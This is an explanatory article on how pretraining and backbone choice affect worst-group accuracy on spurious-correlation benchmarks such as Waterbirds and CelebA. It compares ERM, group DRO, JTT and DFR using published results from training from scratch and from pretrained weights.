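# How Pretraining and Backbone Choice Shape Results on Spurious-Correlation Benchmarks

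## Spurious-correlation benchmarks and the pretrained models they start from

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data even though the cue is not part of what defines the label. A classifier can score well by using the cue, then fail on examples where the cue points to the wrong label. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) mentions two cases from real datasets. Most photographs of a tench (a freshwater fish) in the large image collection ImageNet show a fisherman holding it, and networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital.

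Researchers compare remedies on benchmark datasets where they know the spurious cue in advance. Waterbirds and CelebA are two of the most common. Nearly all results on them come from fine-tuning a network pretrained on a much larger image collection, so a score reflects the pretraining as well as the method being tested.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds to contain a spurious correlation between bird type and background. They cut each bird out of its photograph in CUB, a bird dataset from Caltech, and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of scene photographs. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, "waterbird" and every other species "landbird". The water scenes show ocean or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf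 forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds on land backgrounds.

The bird is the core feature here, the part of the input that defines the label. The background is the spurious feature, a cue that merely goes with the label. A group consists of all examples that share one combination of label and spurious cue, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, give the counts for both datasets:

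| Dataset | Group | Training images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbirds on land | 3,498 (73%) | 467 |
| | waterbirds on water | 1,057 (22%) | 133 |
| | landbirds on water | 184 (4%) | 466 |
| | waterbirds on land | 56 (1%) | 133 |
| CelebA | non-blond women | 71,629 (44%) | 8,535 |
| | non-blond men | 66,874 (41%) | 8,276 |
| | blond women | 22,880 (14%) | 2,874 |
| | blond men | 1,387 (1%) | 182 |

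Some papers attach the Waterbirds counts to the wrong groups. Kirichenko and colleagues, for instance, list the groups in an order that makes the 56 images landbirds on water and the 3,498 images waterbirds on water. In the original paper, the smallest group is waterbirds on land. This is consistent with the class totals, since waterbirds make up 23% of the training set and the swapped order would make them 77%.

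A small calculation shows why average accuracy hides the problem. A rule that ignored the bird and answered "waterbird" whenever the background was water would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. It would be wrong on every one of the other 240. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy (WGA): they compute test accuracy separately within each group and take the lowest figure,

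WGA(*f*) = min over groups *g* of P( *f*(*x*) = *y* | *g* ),

where *f* is the classifier, *x* an image and *y* its label. The background rule has a WGA of zero.

For this measurement to be stable, the test set needs enough images of the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore split each class of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets. When they report average accuracy, they weight the groups by their training proportions, so the average estimates accuracy on data like the training data. Because of the even split, the 1,199-image validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set.

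CelebA consists of celebrity portraits, and the benchmark task is to classify whether the person has blond hair. Hair colour is the core feature and gender the spurious one, since 94% of the training images labelled "blond" show women. The training set has 162,770 images, about 34 times as many as Waterbirds, of which 1,387 show blond men. The correlation was already present in the photographs, so nobody could manufacture extra examples of the rare group. The validation set has only 182 blond men, so classifying one more or one fewer of them correctly changes validation WGA by about half a point.

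The correlation in CelebA is also lopsided. Among men, 98% are not blond, while only 24% of women are blond, so being male predicts the label much better than being female does. The word "minority" can therefore mislead on this dataset, because some authors apply it to every group in which the usual pairing of label and cue fails, including non-blond women, the largest group.

### Backbones, last layers and pretraining

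A typical image classifier has two parts, a backbone and a last layer. The backbone turns an image into a vector of numbers called features. In ResNet-50, the 50-layer convolutional network that most of this literature uses, the vector has 2,048 entries. The last layer is a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and predicts the class with the highest sum. In symbols, *f*(*x*) = *h*(*e*(*x*)), where *e* is the backbone and *h* is the last layer.

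Training from scratch means starting both parts from random weights. Pretraining means training the backbone first on another, usually larger, dataset. The researcher then discards the old last layer, which predicts the wrong classes, attaches a new one, and chooses between two ways of going on:

- Fine-tuning continues to train the whole network on the benchmark's training data, so the features themselves can change.
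- With a frozen backbone, only the new last layer learns. The features stay exactly as pretraining left them.

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) used a frozen backbone for their Waterbirds experiments. They extracted features from each image with a pretrained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and trained a logistic regression (a linear classifier) on random projections of those features.

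The pretraining dataset is most often ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 mutually exclusive classes. It is a subset of the full ImageNet, which has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes according to *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (2021). The full set is called either ImageNet-21K or ImageNet-22k, depending on whether the class count is rounded down or up. Its classes can overlap; for example, it includes both "chair" and "furniture".

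ImageNet contains many birds, and Caltech warns on the CUB download page that images in CUB overlap with images in ImageNet. Waterbirds uses all 11,788 CUB images, split into 4,795 for training, 1,199 for validation and 5,794 for testing. A network pretrained on ImageNet may therefore have already trained on some of the Waterbirds test birds, though against their original backgrounds.

### Four training methods

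Four methods recur throughout the literature. They differ in what they minimise and also in how much they need to know about the groups.

**Empirical risk minimization (ERM)** is ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all *n* training examples, (1/*n*) Σ ℓ. The loss ℓ grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. ERM uses no group labels and weights every image equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land get about 1% of the total weight. In the 2019 experiments, a ResNet-50 trained this way until it fitted the training data reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% WGA on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA.

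**Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO)** replaces the overall average with the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over the network's weights: max over *g* of (1/*n*_g) Σ ℓ, summing over the *n*_g training examples in group *g*.

The algorithm keeps a second set of weights, one per group. At each step it raises a group's weight in proportion to the exponential of that group's loss, rescales the group weights to sum to one, and updates the network with each example's gradient multiplied by its group's weight, so groups with high loss come to dominate the updates. The method needs a group label for every training image.

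Changing the objective alone was not enough, because a large network can fit every training image. The loss is then close to zero in every group, and the worst-group objective has nothing left to correct. On CelebA, group DRO with default settings scored the same 41.1% WGA as ERM. Sagawa and colleagues got the gains by adding strong regularization (a heavy penalty on large weights or early stopping), which kept the network from fitting every image. With the heavy penalty, group DRO reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. ERM with the same penalty scored 21.3% on Waterbirds, worse than with default settings, because a network that cannot fit every image fails on the rare ones first if all images count equally. Adding a term proportional to 1/√*n*_g to each group's loss, to allow for overfitting in small groups, helped on both datasets. The best settings from a wider search gave 91.4%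 on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

**Just Train Twice (JTT)** aims at a similar result without group labels on the training set. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proceed as follows:

1. Train a first network with ERM for a limited number of epochs (passes through the data): 60 on Waterbirds, one on CelebA.
2. Collect the training images that this network misclassifies. These form the error set.
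3. Train a second network with ERM on a dataset in which each error-set image appears many times over, 100 times on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA.

The idea is that a network with limited training learns the easy cue first, so its mistakes fall mostly on examples where the cue misleads. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), which made up 19.1% of the error set compared with 1.2% of the training data. Waterbirds on water were also overrepresented because waterbirds are the rarer label. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered WGA from 86.7% to 80.7%.

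JTT still needs group labels on the validation set to choose its settings. When Liu and colleagues chose them by average validation accuracy instead, WGA dropped from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. With only a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images), WGA was still 86.9%, but with a twentieth it fell to 76.0%.

**Deep feature reweighting (DFR)**, from Kirichenko and colleagues, leaves the backbone alone after ordinary training and repairs only the last layer:

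1. Fine-tune the whole network with ERM on the training set, without group labels.
2. Throw away the last layer, run the validation images through the backbone and store their features.
3. Build a group-balanced set by keeping every image from the smallest validation group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others. On Waterbirds this gives about 500 images.
4. Fit a logistic regression on those features, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Repeat with ten different random draws and average the weights.

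In the balanced set the background no longer predicts the bird, so relying on it doesn't help the new last layer classify the images. DFR uses the same validation group labels as JTT, but to fit the last layer as well as for tuning. Its inventors argue that nearly every method in the field needs group-labelled data for tuning anyway, and that anyone who has such data should use it to find a better model. The argument is reasonable, but DFR's last layer learns from 133 waterbirds on land that the other three methods never train on.

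The scores below come from the comparison that Kirichenko and colleagues published. All of them start from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Method | Group labels on training images | Group labels on validation images | WGA, Waterbirds | WGA, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | none needed | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| JTT | none | for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | all | for tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% |
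| DFR | none | for fitting the last layer and for tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% |

### The standard protocol

The set-up behind that table has become the default. Researchers take a ResNet-50 with ImageNet-1k weights from a public software library, replace its last layer with a two-class one, and fine-tune it on Waterbirds or CelebA with stochastic gradient descent. For each method, they try several learning rates, regularization strengths and stopping points, keep the combination with the best WGA on the group-labelled validation set, and report WGA and average accuracy on the test set. Sagawa and colleagues fixed most of these choices in 2019, and Liu and colleagues reused their grid of learning rates and penalties. Researchers still use this protocol. For example, *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a pretrained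 ResNet-50 on Waterbirds to test a new training method.

The validation set affects how far to trust a score. On Waterbirds it has the same even mix of backgrounds as the test set. A practitioner who held back part of the training data would not have this balance. The dataset's creators acknowledged this and expected tuning to be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set. Tuning may not require group labels, however. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and found that choosing settings by worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, worked surprisingly well.

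Tuning also affects baseline results. Plain ERM with a pretrained ResNet-50 has a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 60.0% or 63.7% in the 2019 paper (depending on the settings searched), 72.6% in the JTT paper, 74.9% in the DFR paper, 68.8% in Izmailov and colleagues and 65.0% in Sadiku and colleagues. Because results for the same method and architecture vary by about 15 points, a gain of two or three points over a baseline copied from another paper is weak evidence for a new method.

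### Features and their weights

A low WGA can have two causes. The backbone's features may carry too little information about the bird, in which case no choice of last layer will help. Or the features may carry enough information, but the last layer puts too much weight on the background.

Kirichenko and colleagues demonstrate the second case. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM on a version of Waterbirds with the usual 95% correlation. The network's WGA was 73.8% on ordinary test images, but rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds of the same birds with plain grey. This was close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. The first network had therefore learned to recognise the birds, but the original backgrounds were changing its predictions.

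The experiment does not show where that ability came from. The network trained on 4,795 Waterbirds images after pretraining on more than a million ImageNet images, some of them of birds. If pretraining supplied most of the bird features, then methods compared on the same ResNet-50 may differ mainly in how well they weight features they all started with, and a method that moves to a stronger backbone may rank higher without being a better method. A WGA score depends on both the backbone's features and how the last layer weights them, so the score alone does not show which of the two explains a difference between methods.

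## Training from scratch compared with starting from pretrained weights

The simplest way to find out how much pretraining contributes to a Waterbirds score is to train the same method with and without it, changing as little else as possible. In *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) did this for ten methods, training each on Waterbirds from ImageNet weights and from random weights and averaging over three runs. Their software package, SpuCo, reimplements the main methods in the field so that researchers can run them under the same conditions.

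### Waterbirds with and without ImageNet weights

Group balancing fills every training batch with equal numbers of images from each group, so it needs group labels on the training set. EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) infers the groups instead. It first trains a reference network with ERM, for a single epoch in these runs. It then searches for a split of the training images into groups whose losses would change most if the reference network's outputs were slightly rescaled. Finally, it runs group DRO on those groups.

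| Method | WGA, pretrained | WGA, from scratch | Average accuracy, pretrained | Average accuracy, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.7% | 12.8% | 97.3% | 88.5% |
| JTT | 83.1% | 15.7% | 90.6% | 85.7% |
| EIIL | 83.5% | 45.5% | 94.2% | 51.1% |
| Group DRO | 85.7% | 50.7% | 94.3% | 65.1% |
| Group balancing | 88.1% | 50.6% | 95.5% | 64.3% |
| DFR | 90.6% | 50.8% | 93.4% | 63.8% |

Every method lost between 35 and 67 points of WGA without the ImageNet weights. The methods left out of the table did no better. DISPEL, a method related to DFR that also retrains only the last layer, had the highest score both from scratch (51.9%) and with pretrained weights (92.7%).

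Starting from pretrained weights improved ERM by 53 points on this dataset, and other choices matter much less. With pretrained weights, replacing plain ERM with DFR added 25 points. Data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and flips) and early stopping together raised pretrained ERM from 65.7% to 80.1%.

The comparison is imperfect because Joshi and colleagues used different settings for the two starts in several methods. Group DRO, for example, had a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight penalty of 1 with ImageNet weights, but 0.0001 for both from scratch. JTT's first network trained for 60 epochs with one start and 30 with the other. Adjusting the settings is fairer than using the same ones for both starts, since a random network has much more to learn. The different settings are also unlikely to explain the gaps. Published scores for pretrained ERM on Waterbirds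 vary by about 15 points with tuning, while ERM lost 53 points here when trained from scratch with the same settings.

### What a score near 50% means

Waterbirds has two classes, so random guessing gives a WGA of about 50%. Apart from sampling noise, a classifier needs some information about the bird to score higher. If it looks only at the background and answers "waterbird" on a fraction *a* of the water scenes, it is right on *a* of the waterbirds on water and 1 − *a* of the landbirds on water. These two accuracies add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or lower.

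Nearly all the from-scratch scores in the table are at or below that ceiling. Neither ERM's 12.8% nor DFR's 50.8% is good evidence that the network can tell a gull from a sparrow. The ERM network classifies mostly by background. DFR's new last layer no longer relies on the background, but the features contain little else it can use.

A method can therefore raise its WGA just by falling to chance. Replacing the pure background rule with a coin toss raises WGA from zero to 50% and lowers average accuracy from 95% to 50%, without making the classifier any better at recognizing birds. EIIL trained from scratch had an average accuracy of 51.1%, which is close to chance, so its 45.5% WGA reflects near-random guessing with somewhat uneven accuracy across groups.

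Group DRO, group balancing and DFR did slightly better than that. Their average accuracy was about 64% while their worst-group accuracy stayed at 50% or just above. A classifier that uses only the background cannot reach both figures, so these networks learned a little about the birds. Joshi and colleagues conclude that none of the ten methods improved notably on random guessing, which is right for worst-group accuracy but slightly understates the average accuracy of these three.

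The argument also explains why JTT and EIIL scored almost the same with ImageNet weights (83.1% and 83.5%) but differed by 30 points when trained from scratch. Without pretraining, JTT stayed close to ERM in average accuracy (85.7% against 88.5%) and kept relying on the background, while EIIL dropped to chance. The 30-point gap reflects how far each method gave up the background cue and is not evidence that EIIL learned more about birds.

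The likely reason is the second stage of each method. EIIL finishes with group DRO, which repeatedly raises the weight of the inferred group with the highest loss. If the network has no usable bird features, the group losses can even out only when its predictions are about equally uncertain for every group. JTT finishes with ordinary ERM on a training set that repeats the examples the first network got wrong. If those examples don't reliably represent the rare groups, nothing in the second stage reduces the network's reliance on the background.

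The errors JTT relies on can be a poor guide to the rare group when a network starts from random weights. Joshi and colleagues also built SpuCoMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a coloured patch as the spurious feature, and trained small networks on it from scratch. When they varied the patch's position more, which makes it harder to learn, JTT's WGA averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 43.7 points across runs. They explain that JTT treats the errors at one chosen epoch as the rare group, but a network that hasn't yet learned the spurious feature makes errors in the common groups too. The same thing may have happened on Waterbirds, where a randomly initialised network has to learn water and land from 4,795 images, but this is an inference from the digit results.

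### Waterbirds and CelebA give different answers

Kirichenko and colleagues had already run this comparison for ERM and DFR in 2022, on both datasets:

| Starting weights | Method | WGA, Waterbirds | WGA, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| ImageNet | DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Random | ERM | 6.9% | 39.8% |
| Random | DFR | 53.9% | 85.0% |

The Waterbirds column agrees well with the SpuCo runs. It also shows that the network's ability to recognise birds came mostly from ImageNet rather than Waterbirds, a question the grey-background experiment left open. Without ImageNet pretraining, a last layer fitted to balanced data gets 53.9%, so the features hold almost no information about the bird. On this dataset, the claim that ordinary training learns the core features anyway is true only for networks that already have most of those features when training starts.

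On Waterbirds, DFR improved worst-group accuracy over ERM by 47 points when the network was trained from scratch, compared with 18 points when it started from ImageNet weights. Most of the 47-point gain came from raising accuracy from the level of a classifier that relies on the background to chance, so the larger gain doesn't show that DFR is more useful on a network that has learned less.

On CelebA, by contrast, DFR from scratch reached 85.0%, only 3.3 points below the pretrained version, with a standard deviation of one to two points between runs. Average accuracy under ERM was no worse from scratch (95.7%, against 95.3% with ImageNet weights). In a variant of DFR that fits the last layer on a balanced subset of the training images, training from scratch scored higher than pretraining, 83.4% to 80.7%, although the runs vary too much to draw a conclusion from the difference. DFR's gain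 over ERM was 45 points from scratch and 41 pretrained, and 85% is far above chance. The case for retraining the last layer on CelebA therefore doesn't depend on pretraining.

The same paper also reports the opposite setup, a frozen ImageNet backbone, which scored 88.7% on Waterbirds and 73.1% on CelebA. Pretrained features therefore nearly solve Waterbirds without fine-tuning, while training from scratch is nearly enough to solve CelebA.

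### Five starting points for one ResNet-50

Izmailov and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from five starting points: random weights, supervised ImageNet pretraining, and three kinds of self-supervised pretraining, which use the ImageNet-1k images but not their labels. SimCLR trains the network to produce similar features for two altered copies of one image and different features for different images. Barlow Twins also matches the features of the two copies, while pushing the entries of the feature vector to carry different information. DINO trains the network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself that receives another view of the image. After training on each benchmark, Izmailov and colleagues retrained the last layer with DFR, so the scores reflect the quality of the features.

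Training from random initialization came last by a wide margin on Waterbirds and by a much smaller one on CelebA. Supervised pretraining did best of the four pretrained initializations, with the self-supervised ones close behind.

The self-supervised networks did nearly as well as the supervised ones without seeing ImageNet's labels, which include many bird species. The benefit of supervised pretraining therefore does not seem to come mainly from learning to name birds. The self-supervised networks did see the bird photographs, so this experiment does not show whether exposure to birds matters or whether a large and varied set of photographs would be enough.

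### Dataset size and task difficulty

Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the contrast between Waterbirds and CelebA to dataset size, arguing that the much smaller Waterbirds has too few images for a network to easily learn a good backbone from scratch. Size must be part of the explanation, but one of their side experiments suggests that other factors also matter.

In that experiment they reset some or all of a network's layers and trained the reset layers on group-balanced validation images only. Resetting the last layer alone gave 93.1% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, much like ordinary DFR. Resetting every layer, which amounts to training from scratch on a tiny balanced dataset, gave 35.6% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA. If they built the balanced set as they did for DFR, it held about 530 images for Waterbirds and 730 for CelebA. A network trained from scratch on perhaps 730 portraits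 thus classified hair colour much more accurately than any from-scratch network in either study classified birds, although the bird networks had 4,795 training images.

Hair colour is easy to learn because it is a colour difference over a large part of a portrait. The "waterbird" class groups species that look different from one another. Gulls, pelicans and mallards share no single colour or outline, and the bird takes up a small part of the picture. A network starting from random weights has to learn what distinguishes these species while the background correctly predicts the label 95% of the time.

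On the text dataset MultiNLI, a large training set did not make up for a lack of pretraining. The task is to say whether the second sentence in a pair contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are the spurious feature because they tend to appear in contradictions. The dataset has about 206,000 training pairs, more than CelebA has images. Izmailov and colleagues trained the language model BERT on it from random weights and from weights pretrained on books and Wikipedia. After DFR, the model trained from random weights reached a WGA of 45.4% and the pretrained model reached 73.8%, while guessing gives 33%. The randomly initialized model still learned the spurious feature, and a last layer trained to detect negation from its features reached 94.9%, compared with 83.6% for the pretrained model.

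Pretraining is unnecessary on the easiest benchmarks. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small convolutional network from random weights on ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in five classes with colour as the spurious feature. With a 95% correlation between colour and class, the same strength as in Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 40.8% for ERM and 91.6% for DFR. When colour matched the class in every training image, ERM's worst-group accuracy was zero, but DFR still reached 77.3%.

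They found similar results with images that stack a digit on top of a second picture, where the digit is the spurious feature. When the correlation was 95% or 99%, a last layer fitted to balanced data classified the second picture almost as well as a network trained without the misleading digit. At 100%, it failed when the second picture was a photograph of a car or a truck, the hardest of the three versions. Networks trained from scratch therefore learn core features alongside spurious ones, as long as there is enough training data for the particular core feature and a few examples break the correlation.

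### SpuCoAnimals, a benchmark for training from scratch

Joshi and colleagues concluded from their Waterbirds results that the field needed a dataset on which pretraining was optional, so they built SpuCoAnimals. It has 42,000 training images, almost nine times as many as Waterbirds, in four classes: landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. Most landbirds appear on land, waterbirds on water, small dogs indoors and big dogs outdoors. Each class has 10,000 training images with its usual background and 500 with the opposite one. The test set has 500 images for each of the eight combinations of class and background.

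All the photographs come from ImageNet and have their original backgrounds. These backgrounds had no labels, so CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web to match pictures with text, sorted the images into groups. It matched each image to the best-fitting caption from a set that included "grass background" and "lake background", and that caption determined the image's group.

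With a ResNet-18 trained from random weights, ERM reached a WGA of 9.5% and an average accuracy of 84.6%. Much of what it learned was about backgrounds. In a breakdown by group, it correctly classified 89.9% of small dogs indoors but only 8.3% of small dogs outdoors. Group balancing with data augmentation had the highest WGA, at 49.1%.

The best from-scratch WGA, 49.1%, is well above the 25% expected by chance with four classes, but it is still below the 50% ceiling for a classifier that always tells birds from dogs but cannot tell the two kinds of bird apart. As with Waterbirds, the ceiling exists because such a classifier's accuracies on landbirds and waterbirds in land scenes add up to at most 100%. The average accuracy of 59.9% suggests that the network had learned somewhat more than birds versus dogs, but SpuCoAnimals is only partly learnable from scratch with a network of this size.

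Researchers cannot rely on the usual ImageNet weights to get better results on SpuCoAnimals, because the pretrained network may have already trained on photographs in the test set. Each SpuCoAnimals class is also made up of ImageNet classes. "Waterbird", for instance, covers goose, flamingo, pelican, albatross and about twenty others, so the network has already learned to separate the classes in finer detail than the benchmark requires. Waterbirds also overlaps with ImageNet, but the problem is milder.

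*Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023), a revised and retitled version of the paper, no longer includes the from-scratch results. For SpuCoAnimals, it uses a ResNet-50 with CLIP weights, which avoids the ImageNet leak, and trains only the final projection layer.

| Method | WGA on SpuCoAnimals, ResNet-18 from scratch | WGA on SpuCoAnimals, ResNet-50 with CLIP weights |
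|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.5% | 39.0% |
| JTT | 11.8% | 57.4% |
| EIIL | 12.9% | 64.9% |
| Group DRO | 36.7% | 67.1% |
| Group balancing | 41.1% | 69.9% |
| DFR | 42.6% | 66.5% |

ERM with CLIP weights nearly matches group DRO and group balancing trained from scratch with full group labels. The two columns also differ in architecture, number of trained layers and tuning, so the starting weights don't account for the whole difference. CLIP itself assigned the images to groups, so the background is by construction something CLIP recognises well, and a CLIP backbone may represent this spurious feature unusually clearly.

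The revision also adds SpuCoSun, which swaps the roles of object and background in Waterbirds. The core feature is the scene, in four classes (recreational, residential, cultural and infrastructure). The spurious feature is an object, such as a ball or a bagel, made with an image generator and pasted into the middle of the scene. In each class, 98.5% of the training images show that class's usual object.

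SpuCoSun includes an estimate of the best score its backbone allows, which Waterbirds comparisons seldom offer. Joshi and colleagues trained the CLIP ResNet-50 with ERM on a version of the dataset with the middle of every picture masked out, including the object, and the worst group scored 71.3%. On the real dataset, the worst group scored 29.3% with ERM and 69.9% with group balancing. On the original scenes, with nothing pasted over them, it scored 82.8%. They take these figures as proof that the methods have significant room to improve. But the masked version is the fairer comparison because the pasted object hides part of the scene, and by that measure group balancing came within 1.4 points of the estimated best score for this backbone.

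A better backbone moved the limit. With a CLIP vision transformer in place of the CLIP ResNet-50, DFR rose from 67.3% to 87.9%.

### Is training from scratch on 4,795 images a fair test?

An obvious objection to the Waterbirds results is that a practitioner with 4,795 photographs of birds would download a pretrained network rather than train from scratch. JTT, group DRO and DFR were all developed on pretrained networks, so failing without pretraining, which they were not designed for, is no mark against them. Joshi and colleagues reply that a pretrained model may not be available in many scenarios, but this is a weak defence for ordinary photographs like those in Waterbirds.

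Training from scratch is a poor basis for comparing methods. Group DRO, group balancing and DFR scored within 0.2 points of each other from scratch, less than the variation between runs of any one of them, but were up to five points apart when pretrained. A ranking based on the from-scratch scores would reflect noise and the difference between models that rely on the background and models that guess at random.

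Training from scratch is also useful as a control, even if nobody would train that way in practice. These runs show that ImageNet pretraining supplies most of the bird features in a standard Waterbirds result. A score of 90% with pretrained weights is therefore good evidence that a method uses bird features that are already present, but poor evidence that it helps a network learn core features in the presence of a spurious one, which is the stated purpose of some methods.

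CelebA and SpuCoAnimals allow a fairer test of the methods because networks trained from scratch do learn something on both. The useful measure is each method's gain over ERM from the same starting weights. DFR's gain on CelebA hardly depended on the starting weights. On SpuCoAnimals, group DRO beat ERM by 27 points from scratch and 28 with CLIP weights, and group balancing beat it by 32 and 31. These gains were almost unchanged even though CLIP weights raised the absolute scores by nearly 30 points.

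JTT and EIIL behaved differently, beating ERM by two and three points from scratch but by 18 and 26 points with CLIP weights. Both infer the groups from the errors or outputs of a first network, which seems to provide little useful information about the groups when it starts from random weights. The size of this effect is uncertain because the architecture and tuning changed along with the weights, but the pattern matches the Waterbirds results, where removing the ImageNet weights hurt JTT more than any other method. For methods that infer groups, gains published on pretrained networks may not carry over to settings without a good pretrained network.

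## Different robustness methods on the same pretrained backbone

The choice of pretrained weights can change a Waterbirds score by 50 points or more, so researchers isolate the effect of a training method by starting every method from the same pretrained backbone. Even then, a higher worst-group accuracy (WGA) may come from better features or only from a better last layer.

### DFR as a measure of feature quality

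Izmailov and colleagues used DFR to separate the two effects. They trained networks with several methods and applied DFR to each, so any remaining difference in WGA reflected the backbones. Group DRO's lead over ERM should have persisted after DFR if its backbone had learned more about birds, and disappeared if group DRO had only found better weights for similar features.

They compared ERM with group DRO and with two simpler methods, which weight the loss by the size of each class or of each group. For group DRO they searched a grid of settings and kept the best by validation WGA. ERM and the two reweighting methods ran with fixed settings that nobody had tuned for WGA, so any bias from tuning favours group DRO. These are the Waterbirds results with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50:

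| Method | WGA as trained | WGA after DFR |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO with early stopping | 90.6% | 90.0% |

Group DRO went from leading by 22 points to trailing by one, and the reweighting methods followed the same pattern. Across all six datasets (four image, two text), no method's features beat ERM's by more than one or two points after DFR. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that robust training helps mainly by improving the last layer. That view has spread, and *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes retraining the last layer on frozen ERM features as the state-of-the-art approach to group robustness.

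Two further results support the same conclusion. DFR could not improve the best group DRO runs, which suggests that group DRO had already found nearly optimal weights for its features. The one exception was a satellite-image dataset, where the validation and test images were newer than the training images and the new last layer could adapt to the change. Most group DRO runs also had poor WGA at the end of training, which is why the method depends on early stopping. DFR restored good WGA in many of these networks. Long training therefore seems to increase the weight on the spurious feature without erasing the backbone's representation of the core feature.

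Weight decay, the penalty on large weights that group DRO needs on these benchmarks, behaves much like early stopping. On CelebA, ERM without weight decay had the lowest WGA of all the settings tried, about five points below the best, but the same network had the highest WGA after DFR. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Waterbirds networks with eight combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and augmentation. WGA ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% under ERM, but only from 88.0% to 93.1% after DFR. Much of the disagreement between published ERM baselines may therefore come from the last layer.

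Data augmentation can affect the features themselves. Random erasing, which blanks out a block of each training image, lowered WGA after DFR on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the block often covers the whole bird, which is small, but rarely the whole background, so training pushes the network more toward learning the background.

Waterbirds is a weak test of whether methods produce different features, because the ImageNet backbone already supplies most of the features needed. CelebA is a stronger test because fine-tuning raises WGA after DFR by about 15 points. This left the robust methods room to improve on ERM, but their WGA after DFR was still within two points of ERM's.

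### What ERM learns about the bird

The grey-background test by Kirichenko and colleagues, in which an ERM network recognised birds well once the background was gone, also covered networks trained with weaker and stronger correlations:

| Training images | WGA, ordinary backgrounds | WGA, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
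| Background always matches bird | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Varying the strength of the correlation changed WGA by more than 50 points on ordinary images but by about one point on grey images. Even a network trained without any images of waterbirds on land recognised waterbirds about as well as the others when the background was removed.

The network in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it had no spurious correlation to learn. It still scored 75.2% on ordinary images, about the same as the network trained with the 95% correlation. Unfamiliar backgrounds alone can lower WGA, so a low score in the middle column doesn't prove that a network learned the cue from its training labels.

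The same pattern appeared when Kirichenko and colleagues made the background the label and the bird the spurious cue. A network trained with the 95% correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% on backgrounds with the bird removed. The networks used whichever cue went with the label and had no fixed preference for backgrounds.

Another measurement suggests why a new last layer works so well here. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the network's output score for each test image with its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The score for the whole image was close to the sum of the other two. The network thus processes bird and background almost independently and adds the results at the end, where a new linear classifier can weight them differently.

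They then trained backbones with ERM on data from which they had removed every image of the rare groups, and fitted the last layer on group-balanced training images that included those groups. WGA rose from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA. The CelebA result is higher than the 80.7% they got when the backbone had also trained on the rare images, probably because a backbone produces unusually clean features for images it has fitted, so a last layer trained on those features learns the wrong weights for new images.

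DFR can't always recover the core feature when the spurious correlation is total. On the stacked images, it failed when the top digit always matched the label and the picture below was a car or a truck. A high score after DFR also doesn't prove that the network learned the core feature. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digits alone, then fitted a last layer to classify the bottom halves. Accuracy was 92.5% when the bottom half was another digit, 92.1% for coats and dresses, and 61.4% for cars and trucks. The score on clothing was high because features for telling a 0 from a 1 happen to separate coats from dresses. Networks trained on the full images with a total correlation did no better than the control on clothing or vehicles. With correlations of 95% or 99%, they beat the control on all three versions, so there they had learned the core feature itself.

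The same caution applies to pretrained backbones, because DFR measures what the features contain, wherever they came from.

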